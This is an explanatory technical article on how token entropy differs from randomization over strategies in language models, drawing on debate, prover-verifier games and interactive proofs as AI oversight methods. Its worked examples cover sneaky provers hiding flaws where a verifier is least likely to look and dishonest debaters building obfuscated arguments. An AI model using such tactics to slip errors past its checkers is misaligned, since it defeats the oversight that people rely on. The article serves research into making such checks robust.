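# Token-level entropy and strategy-level randomization in language model policies

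## Random wording and random choice of strategy

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary and draws the next one from those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different text on every run. Token-level entropy measures how uncertain each draw is. Strategy-level randomization means choosing at random among courses of action that matter to an opponent or a judge, such as different arguments to make, proofs to give or proof steps to check. A model can have either kind of randomness without the other. For example, it can always make the same argument but phrase it in many ways, or it can pick at random from three arguments but present each one in almost the same words every time.

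The distinction matters most for models trained against an opponent, because a player often has to be unpredictable to do well. However, training software usually logs average token entropy, which researchers often read as a measure of variety. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, treats entropy as a proxy for the diversity of a model's output, and its collapse as a severe limit on the range of reasoning the model samples. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but entropy fails as a measure of strategic randomness, for reasons that are mostly arithmetic.

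### Tokens, temperature and entropy

A model's policy is its rule for producing text: a probability for each next token after each context. To get those probabilities the model gives every candidate token $j$ a raw score $z_j$ and converts the scores with the softmax formula,

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user picks. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, and a high one flattens them. The entropy of the draw at step $t$ is then

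$$H_t = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j .$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A certain outcome has entropy 0, a fair coin has $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats, and a fair choice among $k$ options has $\ln k$. An uneven choice has less: 80/20 odds between two tokens come to 0.50 nats. For three candidate tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the temperature works like this:

| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
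|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 |

Entropy varies widely between tokens in real text. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens from the open model Qwen3-8B as it worked on problems from a US mathematics competition at temperature 1. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth had more than 0.672. The most uncertain tokens were mostly connecting words like "however", "thus" and "suppose", while the most certain ones completed words or formulas. They call the uncertain ones forking tokens, and tested whether the name fits by setting the temperature separately for these and the other tokens. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy more at forking tokens than at the others, and raising it at the others could turn the output into nonsense.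 The choice made at a forking token therefore often matters, but the entropy there doesn't show whether it is a choice of strategy.

### Pure and mixed strategies

Rock, paper, scissors is the standard illustration of random choice between strategies. Suppose the winner of a round gets 1 point, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both players 0. Osborne's textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (2004) defines a mixed strategy as a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy as one that puts probability 1 on a single action. Always throwing rock is a pure strategy, and an opponent who notices can win every round by throwing paper. A player who throws rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, does better, but an opponent who always throws paper still earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a round on average. Every reply earns the opponent an average of 0 only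 when the player throws rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. A player's exploitability is how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent who knows the player's strategy can get. It is 1 point for the player who always throws rock and 0.1 for the player who mixes the moves 40/30/30.

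A strategy is random only if the choice varies within the same situation. A player who throws rock on Mondays, paper on Tuesdays and scissors on Wednesdays uses each move a third of the time, but loses to anyone who knows the schedule. Osborne makes a related point about matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A population in which half the people always show heads and half always show tails produces the same frequencies as one in which everybody flips a coin. A language model can be like the first population. It may vary its arguments from question to question but always use the same argument on any one question, so it plays a pure strategy every time even though a pooled sample of its answers looks diverse.

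Two kinds of training put language models into games of this sort. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one of them, debate, in which two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. One agent's win is the other's loss, and the agents learn by self-play. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that at equilibrium both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

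In prover–verifier training, one model writes solutions and another checks them. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes training a single language model over successive rounds to play two provers, each with its own prompt. The helpful prover tries to convince a small verifier of correct solutions, and the sneaky prover tries to convince it of wrong ones. A later variant, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), uses a fixed model to solve the problems and trains a second model to translate the solutions into a form that is easier to check. The strategic choice in these games might be a line of argument, the place where a sneaky prover puts its error, or the step a verifier inspects. Carrying out any of these choices may take hundreds of tokens.

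### Splitting the entropy of a text

Fix a situation $x$, say a debate question together with everything the two sides have said so far. Let $Y$ be the whole text that the model writes next. Now suppose somebody has sorted the possible texts into groups, with texts that follow the same strategy in the same group, and let $S$ be the group that $Y$ falls into, its strategy label. Then

$$H(Y\mid x) = H(S\mid x) + H(Y\mid S, x).$$

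The first term on the right is the strategy entropy, the uncertainty about which strategy the model will follow. The second is the wording entropy, the remaining uncertainty about the text once the strategy is known. A pure strategy has a strategy entropy of 0, however random the wording is.

The equation follows from the chain rule for entropy and the assumption that a text determines its strategy label. The chain rule gives $H(Y,S\mid x) = H(S\mid x) + H(Y\mid S,x)$ for any two random quantities. Under the assumption, the label adds no uncertainty once the text is known, so the left side reduces to $H(Y\mid x)$. If a grader puts the same text in different groups on different days, the equality fails, and the grader's inconsistency is counted as strategy entropy that the model doesn't have.

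The total on the left also connects to the token entropies:

$$H(Y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|Y|} H_t\Big].$$

In words, the entropy of the text is the expected sum of the token entropies along it. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its negative logarithm is a sum with one term per token. When the first $t-1$ tokens are fixed, the average of the $t$-th term over the possible next tokens is $H_t$ by definition. Averaging $H_t$ over the possible beginnings and summing over $t$ gives the formula.

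The one complication is that texts differ in length. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by counting the $t$-th term only for texts that reach a $t$-th token. The first $t-1$ tokens determine whether a text does. The paper proves that the identity holds whenever the total entropy is finite. Its experiments are on speech recognition, but the theorem covers any model that writes token by token. *AEM* (2026) contains the same result for agents that act over many turns, where the entropies of the separate responses add up in the same way.

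One can estimate the total entropy fairly easily by sampling texts, adding up the token entropies along each, and averaging the sums. The texts must come from the same distribution used to compute the entropies, at the same temperature. This rules out texts from beam search, which keeps only the most likely continuations.

The figure in a typical training log is a different quantity. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, define policy entropy as

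$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|Y|} H_t\Big],$$

with the expectation running over prompts as well as over texts. In their example, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model under a common reinforcement-learning method, this figure started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within the first 50 training steps and soon came close to zero.

Multiplying the logged average by the average text length doesn't recover the total. Suppose half of a model's texts are 10 tokens long and average 1 nat per token, while the other half are 1,000 tokens long and average 0.1. Their sums are 10 and 100 nats, which average 55. The logged figure is 0.55 and the average length is 505, so their product is 278, about five times too high. Because the logged figure is also pooled over prompts, it can't show whether the model is unpredictable on any particular question.

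*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced semantic entropy (entropy over groups of answers that share a meaning), points out that long answers dominate an unnormalized estimate because the negative log-probability of a text grows in proportion to its length. Dividing by length corrects for this, but it assumes that the expected uncertainty doesn't depend on length. That assumption fails for choices of strategy. A choice among three equally likely arguments has an entropy of 1.10 nats whether the speech that follows is short or long, but doubling the length of the speech halves what the choice contributes to the average.

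### Two debaters

Debater A makes the same argument every time, in 400 tokens. At each position it chooses between two near-synonyms with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.5 nats of entropy per token and 200 nats in total, as much as a uniform choice among roughly $7 \times 10^{86}$ texts. All 200 nats are wording entropy. The strategy entropy is 0 because the argument never changes, so an opponent who has debated A once can prepare the rebuttal in advance.

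Debater B uses its first token to pick one of three arguments, with probability one third each, and then writes the remaining 399 tokens almost deterministically. Its total entropy is about $\ln 3 = 1.10$ nats, or 0.003 nats per token, and nearly all of it is strategy entropy. An opponent who prepares for a single argument guesses right one time in three.

By average token entropy, A is about 180 times as random as B. Only B mixes. It helps to add a third debater, C, who picks an argument the way B does and then phrases it the way A does:

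| Debater | Average token entropy | Total entropy | Strategy entropy | Wording entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| B | 0.003 | 1.10 | 1.10 | about 0 |
| C | 0.501 | 200.6 | 1.10 | 199.5 |

Policies A and C would look the same on a training curve, though one plays a pure strategy and the other mixes evenly over three, because strategy entropy is small compared with wording entropy. Strategy entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of strategies, which is only 4.6 nats for a hundred strategies, while wording entropy keeps growing as the text gets longer.

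Changing the temperature, the usual way to control randomness, doesn't separate them either. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 sharpens A's 80/20 choices to about 94/6 and cuts A's total entropy from 200 nats to 89, even though A isn't mixing strategies. B's three options have equal scores, which stay equal at any temperature above zero, so its mixing doesn't change.

Strategy entropy is part of the total token entropy of an answer, so a total near zero rules out mixing strategies. A near-zero average per token doesn't rule it out, because small values add up over a long answer. Xu and colleagues allowed their 7-billion-parameter model up to 3,000 tokens per answer. At that length, an average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 3 nats, enough for an even choice among 20 strategies.

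Something like the gap between A and B appears in real training runs. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified phrases that steer a solution, such as "let's try a different approach". They clustered three- to five-word sequences by meaning and kept the clusters that recur across many solutions. They then tracked the entropy of the distribution over these phrases separately from token entropy. In several models, token entropy fell early in training while the variety of steering phrases rose. Token entropy fell because most tokens belong to routine calculation, and the models had come to assign high probability to particular tokens there. The entropy of the routine steps that followed a given steering phrase stayed roughly flat.

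That is close to measuring $H(S\mid x)$ and $H(Y\mid S,x)$ separately, and it is good evidence that a falling average can hide growing higher-level variety. But it doesn't quite measure mixing, because one solution contains many steering phrases, and a model could use a wider range of them while following the same plan on a given problem every time.

*DyJR* (2026), which presents a training method that keeps a model able to produce its recent successful solutions, states that alternative tokens need not be alternative ways of reasoning, and it pairs its token statistics with a separate analysis of the kinds of solution. In a control run, rewarding token entropy directly gave an average accuracy of 29.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 29.8% without the reward and 34.1% with the paper's own method. Accuracy is only indirect evidence about strategy, and the control was a single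 run, but the result is consistent with the fact that an entropy bonus rewards A's kind of randomness as much as B's.

### Choosing the groups

Everything above depends on how texts are grouped into strategies, which the mathematics doesn't determine. If every text is its own group, all the entropy is strategy entropy, and A counts as mixing heavily among strategies. If all texts are in one group, no policy mixes. Splitting a group never lowers the strategy entropy, and merging groups never raises it, while the total entropy stays the same.

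Counting two arguments as one strategy can change the strategy entropy substantially. Suppose two of Debater B's three arguments rest on the same premise, so one rebuttal defeats both. If they are counted as one strategy, its probability is two thirds. The strategy entropy then falls from 1.10 to 0.64 nats and the wording entropy rises by 0.46 nats, even though B's behavior hasn't changed.

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, address the same issue for single tokens. They divide the vocabulary into "scaffold" (connectives and formatting) and "content" (everything else), and split the entropy of each draw into three parts: whether a scaffold token comes next, which scaffold token, and which content token. The split is exact for any division of the vocabulary, but what the parts measure depends on the division, which they call a modelling choice.

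Separating uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about content also changes conclusions. In one constructed example, raw entropy is higher at a position between two thoughts than at a position in the middle of a calculation, although uncertainty about content is 0.08 nats at the first and 1.34 at the second. Someone using raw entropy to find where the calculation could have gone another way would pick the wrong position. When the scaffold was defined as a fixed list of 71 connectives plus formatting tokens, it accounted for 26 to 41% of the most uncertain fifth of positions in models with heavy mathematical training or distillation from a stronger reasoner, and for 0 to 3% in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models.

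Some connectives affect what the model writes next, so they are not just wording. A "wait", for example, can start a second look at the problem. The same paper reports 0.81 nats of mutual information between a connective and the first content token after it in one distilled reasoning model. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Grouping texts into strategies therefore needs a justification from outside the text, and in a game the natural source is the payoffs. Two throws of rock count as one move because they beat and lose to the same replies, even if the players hold their fists differently. Similarly, two debate speeches belong together if every reply does equally well against both, and a verifier's two reports belong together if they catch the same errors. This test is harder to apply to debate than to a hand game because nobody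 can try every reply and human judges respond to phrasing. If a rebuttal defeats the blunt version of A's argument but not a hedged version, the hedge is part of the strategy, and some of A's 200 nats come from the choice of strategy as well as the wording.

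## When a checker or a debater needs to mix

Payoffs also determine whether a player has any reason to randomize. Randomizing helps only if the opponent must act without seeing the choice and would do better by predicting it. A chess player gains nothing by picking moves at random, because the opponent sees each move before replying. A tax office does gain by choosing at random which lines to audit, because if it audited the same line of every return, filers would soon misreport the others. Proof checking and debate can each resemble either case, depending on who moves when and what each side sees.

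### A proof with three steps

Suppose a prover tries to get a verifier to accept a false claim. The proof has three steps, and the prover must put a flaw in exactly one of them. The verifier has time to check one step. It can't tell where the flaw is without checking, but it always finds the flaw if it checks the right step. The prover scores 2 points for an undetected flaw in step one, 1 point for an undetected flaw in step two or three, and 0 for a detected flaw. The verifier loses whatever the prover gains.

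If the verifier checks step $i$ with probability $q_i$, a flaw there gets through with probability $1-q_i$. The prover's average payoffs for the three steps are therefore

$$2(1-q_1), \qquad 1-q_2, \qquad 1-q_3 .$$

A prover who knows these probabilities puts the flaw where the payoff is largest. The verifier can lower the largest payoff by checking that step more often and the others less, until all three payoffs are equal. If the common payoff is $c$, then $q_1 = 1 - c/2$ and $q_2 = q_3 = 1 - c$. Because the probabilities add up to 1, $3 - 2.5c = 1$, which gives $c = 0.8$ and checking probabilities of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

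The prover's mix follows in the same way. If the flaw is in step $i$ with probability $p_i$, the prover's average payoff without any checks is $2p_1 + p_2 + p_3$, and checking a step removes that step's term. The verifier does best to remove the largest term, so the prover makes the terms equal by setting $2p_1 = p_2 = p_3$, which gives (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The sum is then 1.2, and any check removes 0.4, so the prover can secure 0.8. The verifier can also hold the prover to 0.8, so 0.8 is the value of the game, the prover's average payoff at equilibrium. The prover uses the step with the highest payoff least, because the verifier checks it most.

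### Exploitability

As a formula, the exploitability of a strategy $\sigma$ is

$$\mathrm{expl}(\sigma) = \max_{\tau}\, u(\sigma,\tau) - v ,$$

where $u(\sigma,\tau)$ is the opponent's average payoff from the reply $\tau$ and $v$ is the opponent's equilibrium payoff. The opponent knows the probabilities in $\sigma$ but not the outcome of the draw. It is enough to try the pure replies one by one, since a mixture of replies earns an average of what they earn separately, which can't exceed the best of them. For five ways of checking the three-step proof, the results are:

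| Checks on steps 1, 2, 3 | Strategy entropy (nats) | Prover's best payoff | Verifier's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 0.53 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

Uniform checking has the highest entropy possible with three strategies, yet the verifier loses a third more with it than by checking step one every time. The checking probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) have the same entropy, but the first is optimal and the second is worse than uniform. Training should therefore aim for the optimal distribution, and a bonus for strategy entropy would push the verifier past it, toward uniform checking.

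The right distribution depends on the stakes. If all three flaws paid 1, the verifier would check each step with equal probability in equilibrium. If a flaw in step three paid only 0.5, the verifier should never check that step, because checking steps one and two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 limits the prover to 0.67, and a flaw in step three earns less than that. So a strategy's absence from a sample doesn't necessarily mean the player is mixing incorrectly.

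Results against a fixed opponent don't measure exploitability either. Against the equilibrium verifier, the prover earns 0.8 wherever it puts the flaw, so always putting it in step two does as well as mixing. Being predictable hurts the prover only when the verifier adapts and checks step two every time, which cuts the prover's payoff to 0.

### Random questions in interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power decides whether to accept a claim by questioning a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) applies this idea to neural networks and uses the standard definition, which bounds two errors. The completeness error $\epsilon_c$ bounds how often the verifier rejects a true claim from the honest prover. The soundness error $\epsilon_s$ bounds how often any prover can get the verifier to accept a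 false claim. The system is valid if $\epsilon_c + \epsilon_s < 1$.

By this standard, uniform checking is better than checking only step one because all undetected flaws count equally, whereas checking only step one was better with payoffs of 2, 1 and 1. A verifier that checks one of three steps, chosen uniformly at random, accepts every correct proof and misses a flaw two thirds of the time, so it is valid. Ten independent checks of the same proof would miss the flaw with probability $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 0.017. A verifier that always checks step one has a soundness error of 1, and repeating the check doesn't help.

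A prover can work out a deterministic verifier's questions before the conversation starts, so for any false claim it either has a set of answers that always works or has none. The soundness error is therefore 1 or 0, and validity rules out 1. But a soundness error of 0 is a severe restriction, because if no conversation about a false claim can end in acceptance, the transcript of an accepting conversation, including the verifier's random draws, is already a proof that anyone can check without questioning the prover.

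Hammond and Adam-Day write that interactive proofs without soundness error cover only NP, the problems where a "yes" has a written proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. With random questions and some soundness error, they cover PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues give the example of perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, where the obvious proof that a position is won would have to cover an enormous tree of replies. A deterministic verifier can't check claims like this unless they turn out to have short proofs.

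Hammond and Adam-Day also trained small networks to decide whether two graphs of about ten nodes are the same graph with the nodes relabeled, a problem where asking questions helps. The verifier can pick a random node in one graph and ask the prover for the matching node in the other. If it always asked about the same node, a prover would need only one convincing match to pass off two different graphs as the same. Verifiers that could question a single prover learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly, while those that only received a message didn't improve. This fits the theory, although accuracy alone doesn't show that the trained verifiers picked their nodes at random. Verifiers that could question two provers didn't improve either, which Hammond and Adam-Day attribute to the two-prover method being harder to learn.

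### When the prover says where to look

Some claims need no random checking because the prover can point to the evidence. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with images that may contain a blue plus sign. The prover, which always argues for "yes", sends a pair of coordinates, and the verifier looks there. Accepting only if there is a plus at that spot is a pure strategy that no prover can exploit. The verifier can confirm that something exists by checking one place the prover names, but a claim that a proof has no errors could fail at any step.

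Their game consists of a single message and a verdict. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions that differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players learn the problem:

- If the verifier knows the problem before it chooses its rule, it can choose the rule that always outputs the right answer to that problem, and learns nothing about checking.
- If the prover chooses first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the answer.
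- If the verifier chooses first and the problem comes later, the equilibria are exactly the protocols without errors of either kind.
- If both choose at once and the problem comes later, every error-free protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover.

The analysis assumes that some deterministic verifier makes no errors. The good equilibria therefore don't need mixing, and the verifier loses nothing by announcing its rule. In the three-step game, by contrast, a verifier would lose 1.0 per proof if it had to announce a single step, but 0.8 if it announced only its probabilities.

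Hammond and Adam-Day show what happens without that assumption in a small example. The input is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the verifier should accept odd numbers. The prover has three rules for turning an input into a message. The verifier has three acceptance rules, which it can mix: accept the messages 1 and 2, accept 0 and 1, or accept everything. On odd inputs the prover can send 1, which all three acceptance rules accept. On input 0 it always sends 0, and on input 2 it can send 0 or 2. So if the verifier uses only one acceptance rule, the prover can succeed every time on at least one even input.

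The paper's verifier randomizes, accepting only messages in {1, 2} with probability 5/8 and only messages in {0, 1} with probability 3/8. It accepts every odd input for which the prover sends 1, and accepts an even input at most 5/8 of the time, so it is valid against these three provers. (A prover that could send 1 on even inputs would always win.) But validity doesn't make it part of an equilibrium, because a prover that has been sending 0 on input 2 can raise its chance of acceptance from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending 2 instead.

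The paper also uses the example to argue the converse, that an equilibrium can fail to be valid, but this part of the proof mistakenly assumes that two of the prover's rules lead to rejection on input 3. By the paper's own formulas, the prover sends 1 under both rules, which every verifier accepts. Under these formulas, the verifier's best commitment is an even split between {1, 2} and {0, 1}, which has a soundness error of 1/2 and is valid.

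The verifier has to mix in this example because its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer, so the loss is infinite if that probability is zero. If the game scored average accuracy instead, always accepting {1, 2} would do as well as the 50/50 mix, because the first is wrong every time on one even input and the second is wrong half the time on two even inputs.

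### Debates where everything is visible

In the original debate proposal, the agents take turns, and each sees everything said so far. The last speaker knows the whole transcript and can choose the statement most likely to win over the judge. The previous speaker can anticipate that choice, and so on back to the opening statement. This reasoning, called backward induction, gives each debater a fixed best statement for every possible transcript, with ties broken in any way. Randomizing gives a debater no advantage, because the opponent sees the actual statement before replying.

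Irving and colleagues express a debate of two statements on a question $q$ as

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y),$$

where $H$ is the judge's verdict. The first debater wins if there is a statement $x$ that no reply $y$ defeats. Such a statement wins even if the opponent knew it was coming. A debater that makes the same argument every time, like Debater A in the previous section, may therefore have an exploitability of 0.

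Debaters may choose their opening answers at the same time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzes this version. The debaters then argue in turns with everything visible, so each pair of answers has a definite value under best play. Choosing an answer therefore amounts to playing a matrix game like rock-paper-scissors. If the rules treat both debaters alike, the game's value is 0, and debaters need to mix exactly when every answer loses to some other answer.

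When debate is used as a safety method, stating the true answer every time is optimal if it wins or ties against every false answer. So if the debaters have to mix over their answers, the true answer must lose to at least one false answer under best play, which would be a sign that the judge isn't good enough.

Kovařík and Carey also solve a simplified game in which debaters answer simultaneously, take turns revealing facts, and are scored by how close their answers are to the judge's final estimate. Any answer within a certain interval is optimal, so debaters can mix but don't need to. When the facts are independent pieces of evidence, the interval shrinks to one number, though not necessarily the true one.

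### Simultaneous statements and hidden information

An argument can require mixing when both sides act simultaneously. Suppose a speech has two weak points. The speaker has time to defend one, the critic has time to attack one, and the critic wins by attacking the undefended point. If they take turns, whoever goes second always wins by responding to the other's choice. If they act at once, each has to choose between the points with equal probability, and the critic wins half the time.

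Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters make their statements simultaneously if speaking first or second turns out to be an advantage. They warn that this may make the game noisier or harder to learn, and that it replaces optimal play with general equilibria, which can be mixed.

A debater with private information may need to mix even when the debaters take turns. Suppose it challenges claims only when it has evidence against them. The opponent can then treat every challenge as a warning and retreat to a safer claim. Sometimes challenging without evidence makes the warning less reliable, much as bluffing does in poker. This reason to mix disappears if the debaters share all their evidence.

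Limited computing power can create something like private information. Irving and colleagues point out that debaters can see each other's statements but not each other's thinking, so a game that is formally fully visible partly behaves like one with hidden information. If the rebuttal to Debater A's fixed argument takes longer to find than a debate allows, the fixed argument becomes a weakness, because an opponent can look for the rebuttal beforehand. One of their proposals is to show each debater the other's internal activations, which would bring the game closer to full visibility.

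### When the judge can check only one step

A second debater can help a judge who can check only one step, as in the three-step game. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which honest debaters need only a feasible amount of computation and the judge needs very little. In one protocol, debater A writes out a whole computation, debater B names a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest A passes whichever step B names, and an honest B can rerun the computation to find a real error. Both honest strategies can be pure. In the three-step game, a critic like B would cut the prover's payoff from 0.8 to 0, because the critic chooses the step after seeing the proof.

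The same paper has another protocol for computations that depend on human judgments, which can vary from person to person. In this protocol, honest debaters do have to randomize. At each step, A states the probability that the next bit is 1. Each side then supplies a number between 0 and 1, which an honest debater draws uniformly at random. The protocol adds the two numbers, drops the whole-number part, and sets the bit to 1 if the result is at most A's stated probability. If either number is uniform and independent of the other, the result is uniform too, so a dishonest debater can't steer it. If the honest side's number were predictable, the opponent could pick its own number to get the bit it wanted.

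To keep the two numbers independent, the protocol gets them from separate copies of the debaters that can't communicate. In this case maximum entropy is the right target. But the protocol only needs a random number that neither side controls, so it doesn't have to come from a debater. The paper's formalization of the protocol in the proof checker Lean takes its random numbers from outside, so the debaters don't need to mix.

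All this assumes that an honest critic can find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) deals with arguments built so that it can't. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a large number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains none. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding a range that contains one may be infeasible. In ordinary recursive debate, the critic picks one part of the argument to examine further, and against such an argument it can do little better than pick at random. With $q$ parts at each of $d$ levels, it reaches the flaw with probability $1/q^d$. With ten parts and four levels, that is once in 10,000 debates, which is far too rare to train on.

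Prover–estimator debate replaces the random pick with stated probabilities. The prover breaks its claim into parts, and the estimator says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part to examine further and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. If the prover gets the direction right, its reward increases with the size of the estimator's error. If one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true. If the prover then picks a true part, the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points.

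The players take turns, and each sees the other's messages. The protocol needs random draws from the estimator's probabilities, but a trusted outside source makes them. The estimator can therefore write the same numbers every time it sees the same parts, with no entropy in its own output.

The protocol is designed for an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds to it. An honest prover can use one pure strategy against every estimator if it can answer all the parts correctly and small errors in their probabilities don't change the conclusion much. The guarantee for the estimator is weaker. For every fixed prover, there is an estimator, using moderately more computation, that keeps the prover from gaining much by lying. The same estimator may not work against every prover, so a new prover might still exploit predictable errors in an estimator trained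 against an old one.

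## Measuring entropy over meanings and over methods of proof

Measuring strategy entropy requires a sample of texts written in the same situation and a rule that sorts them into strategies. Researchers have developed such rules for short factual answers, which they group by meaning, and for solutions to mathematics problems, which they group by method. Neither line of work involves a game, but debate speeches would need the same kind of rule, and the two cases show where such a rule can go wrong.

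### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* uses semantic entropy to predict which of a model's answers are wrong. A model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer on each run, so disagreement in meaning between samples suggests an error in a way that different wording alone does not. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over the three texts is 0.94 nats. Merging the two answers that mean the same thing gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

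The grouping rule is two-way entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers share a meaning if each entails the other. The check includes the question, because "Paris" on its own doesn't state anything. A smaller language model labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neither. Each new answer joins the first group whose representative it matches, or starts a new group. When the researchers labelled 300 answers by hand, the automatic check was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

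The probability of a meaning $c$ is the total probability of all the texts that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those totals:

$$p(c\mid x) = \sum_{s\in c} p(s\mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c p(c\mid x)\ln p(c\mid x).$$

This is the strategy entropy $H(S\mid x)$ with meanings as the strategy labels. Nobody can list every possible text, so the probabilities have to come from a sample. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give two ways to estimate them. The count-based estimate is the share of the $N$ samples that fall into each group. The probability-weighted estimate adds up the model's own probabilities for the sampled texts in each group and rescales the sums to 1:

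$$\hat p_{\text{count}}(c) = \frac{n_c}{N}, \qquad \hat p_{\text{weighted}}(c) = \frac{\sum_{s\in c} p(s\mid x)}{\sum_{s} p(s\mid x)},$$

where both sums run over the distinct texts in the sample. Suppose ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" come out like this:

| Text | Times drawn | Model's probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.40 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 2 | 0.15 | Canberra |
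| The capital is Canberra | 1 | 0.05 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.20 | Sydney |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.05 | Melbourne |

Counting gives the three meanings probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.80 nats. The weighted estimate starts from sums of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05. Dividing these by their total of 0.85 gives probabilities of 0.71, 0.24 and 0.06, with an entropy of 0.75 nats. If every text were its own group, the entropy from counting would rise from 0.80 to 1.47 nats. The additional 0.67 nats is wording entropy.

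Read literally, the formula printed in *Semantic Uncertainty* averages $-\ln p(c\mid x)$ over the groups with equal weight. For the count-based probabilities above, this gives 1.42 nats, more than the maximum possible entropy of 1.10 nats for three groups. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting each group by its probability.

### How well it predicts errors

The standard score for such a warning sign is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. With ten samples per question from the 30-billion-parameter OPT language model, semantic entropy scored 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a supplied passage. Counting the groups scored 0.79 and 0.66. On the trivia questions, the ten samples fell into an average of 3.89 groups when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it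 was right.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test with six newer models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. The difference is good evidence that the groups capture something real. But AUROC depends only on how a measure ranks the questions, so a measure can score well even if the probabilities behind it are inaccurate, and exploitability depends on those probabilities.

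Some of the errors came from the grouping. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The date entails the year but not vice versa, so the rule put the answers in separate groups, which made the model look uncertain.

### Fewer samples

Sampling five to ten answers multiplies the compute needed for every question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid this by training a linear classifier on a model's internal activations to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low. The probe needs only one answer, or none if it uses the activations at the end of the question. For short answers, probes on the later layers distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. In one test, adding a passage that contained the answer lowered the semantic entropy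 of Llama-2-7B from 1.84 to 0.50 nats, and the probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had no such passages.

Probes for semantic entropy also predicted errors on unfamiliar tasks better than probes trained directly on correctness, though not as well as full sampling. In a game, a probe could indicate when a model is likely to vary its argument, but not whether it mixes well, since an optimal mix and a poor one can have the same entropy.

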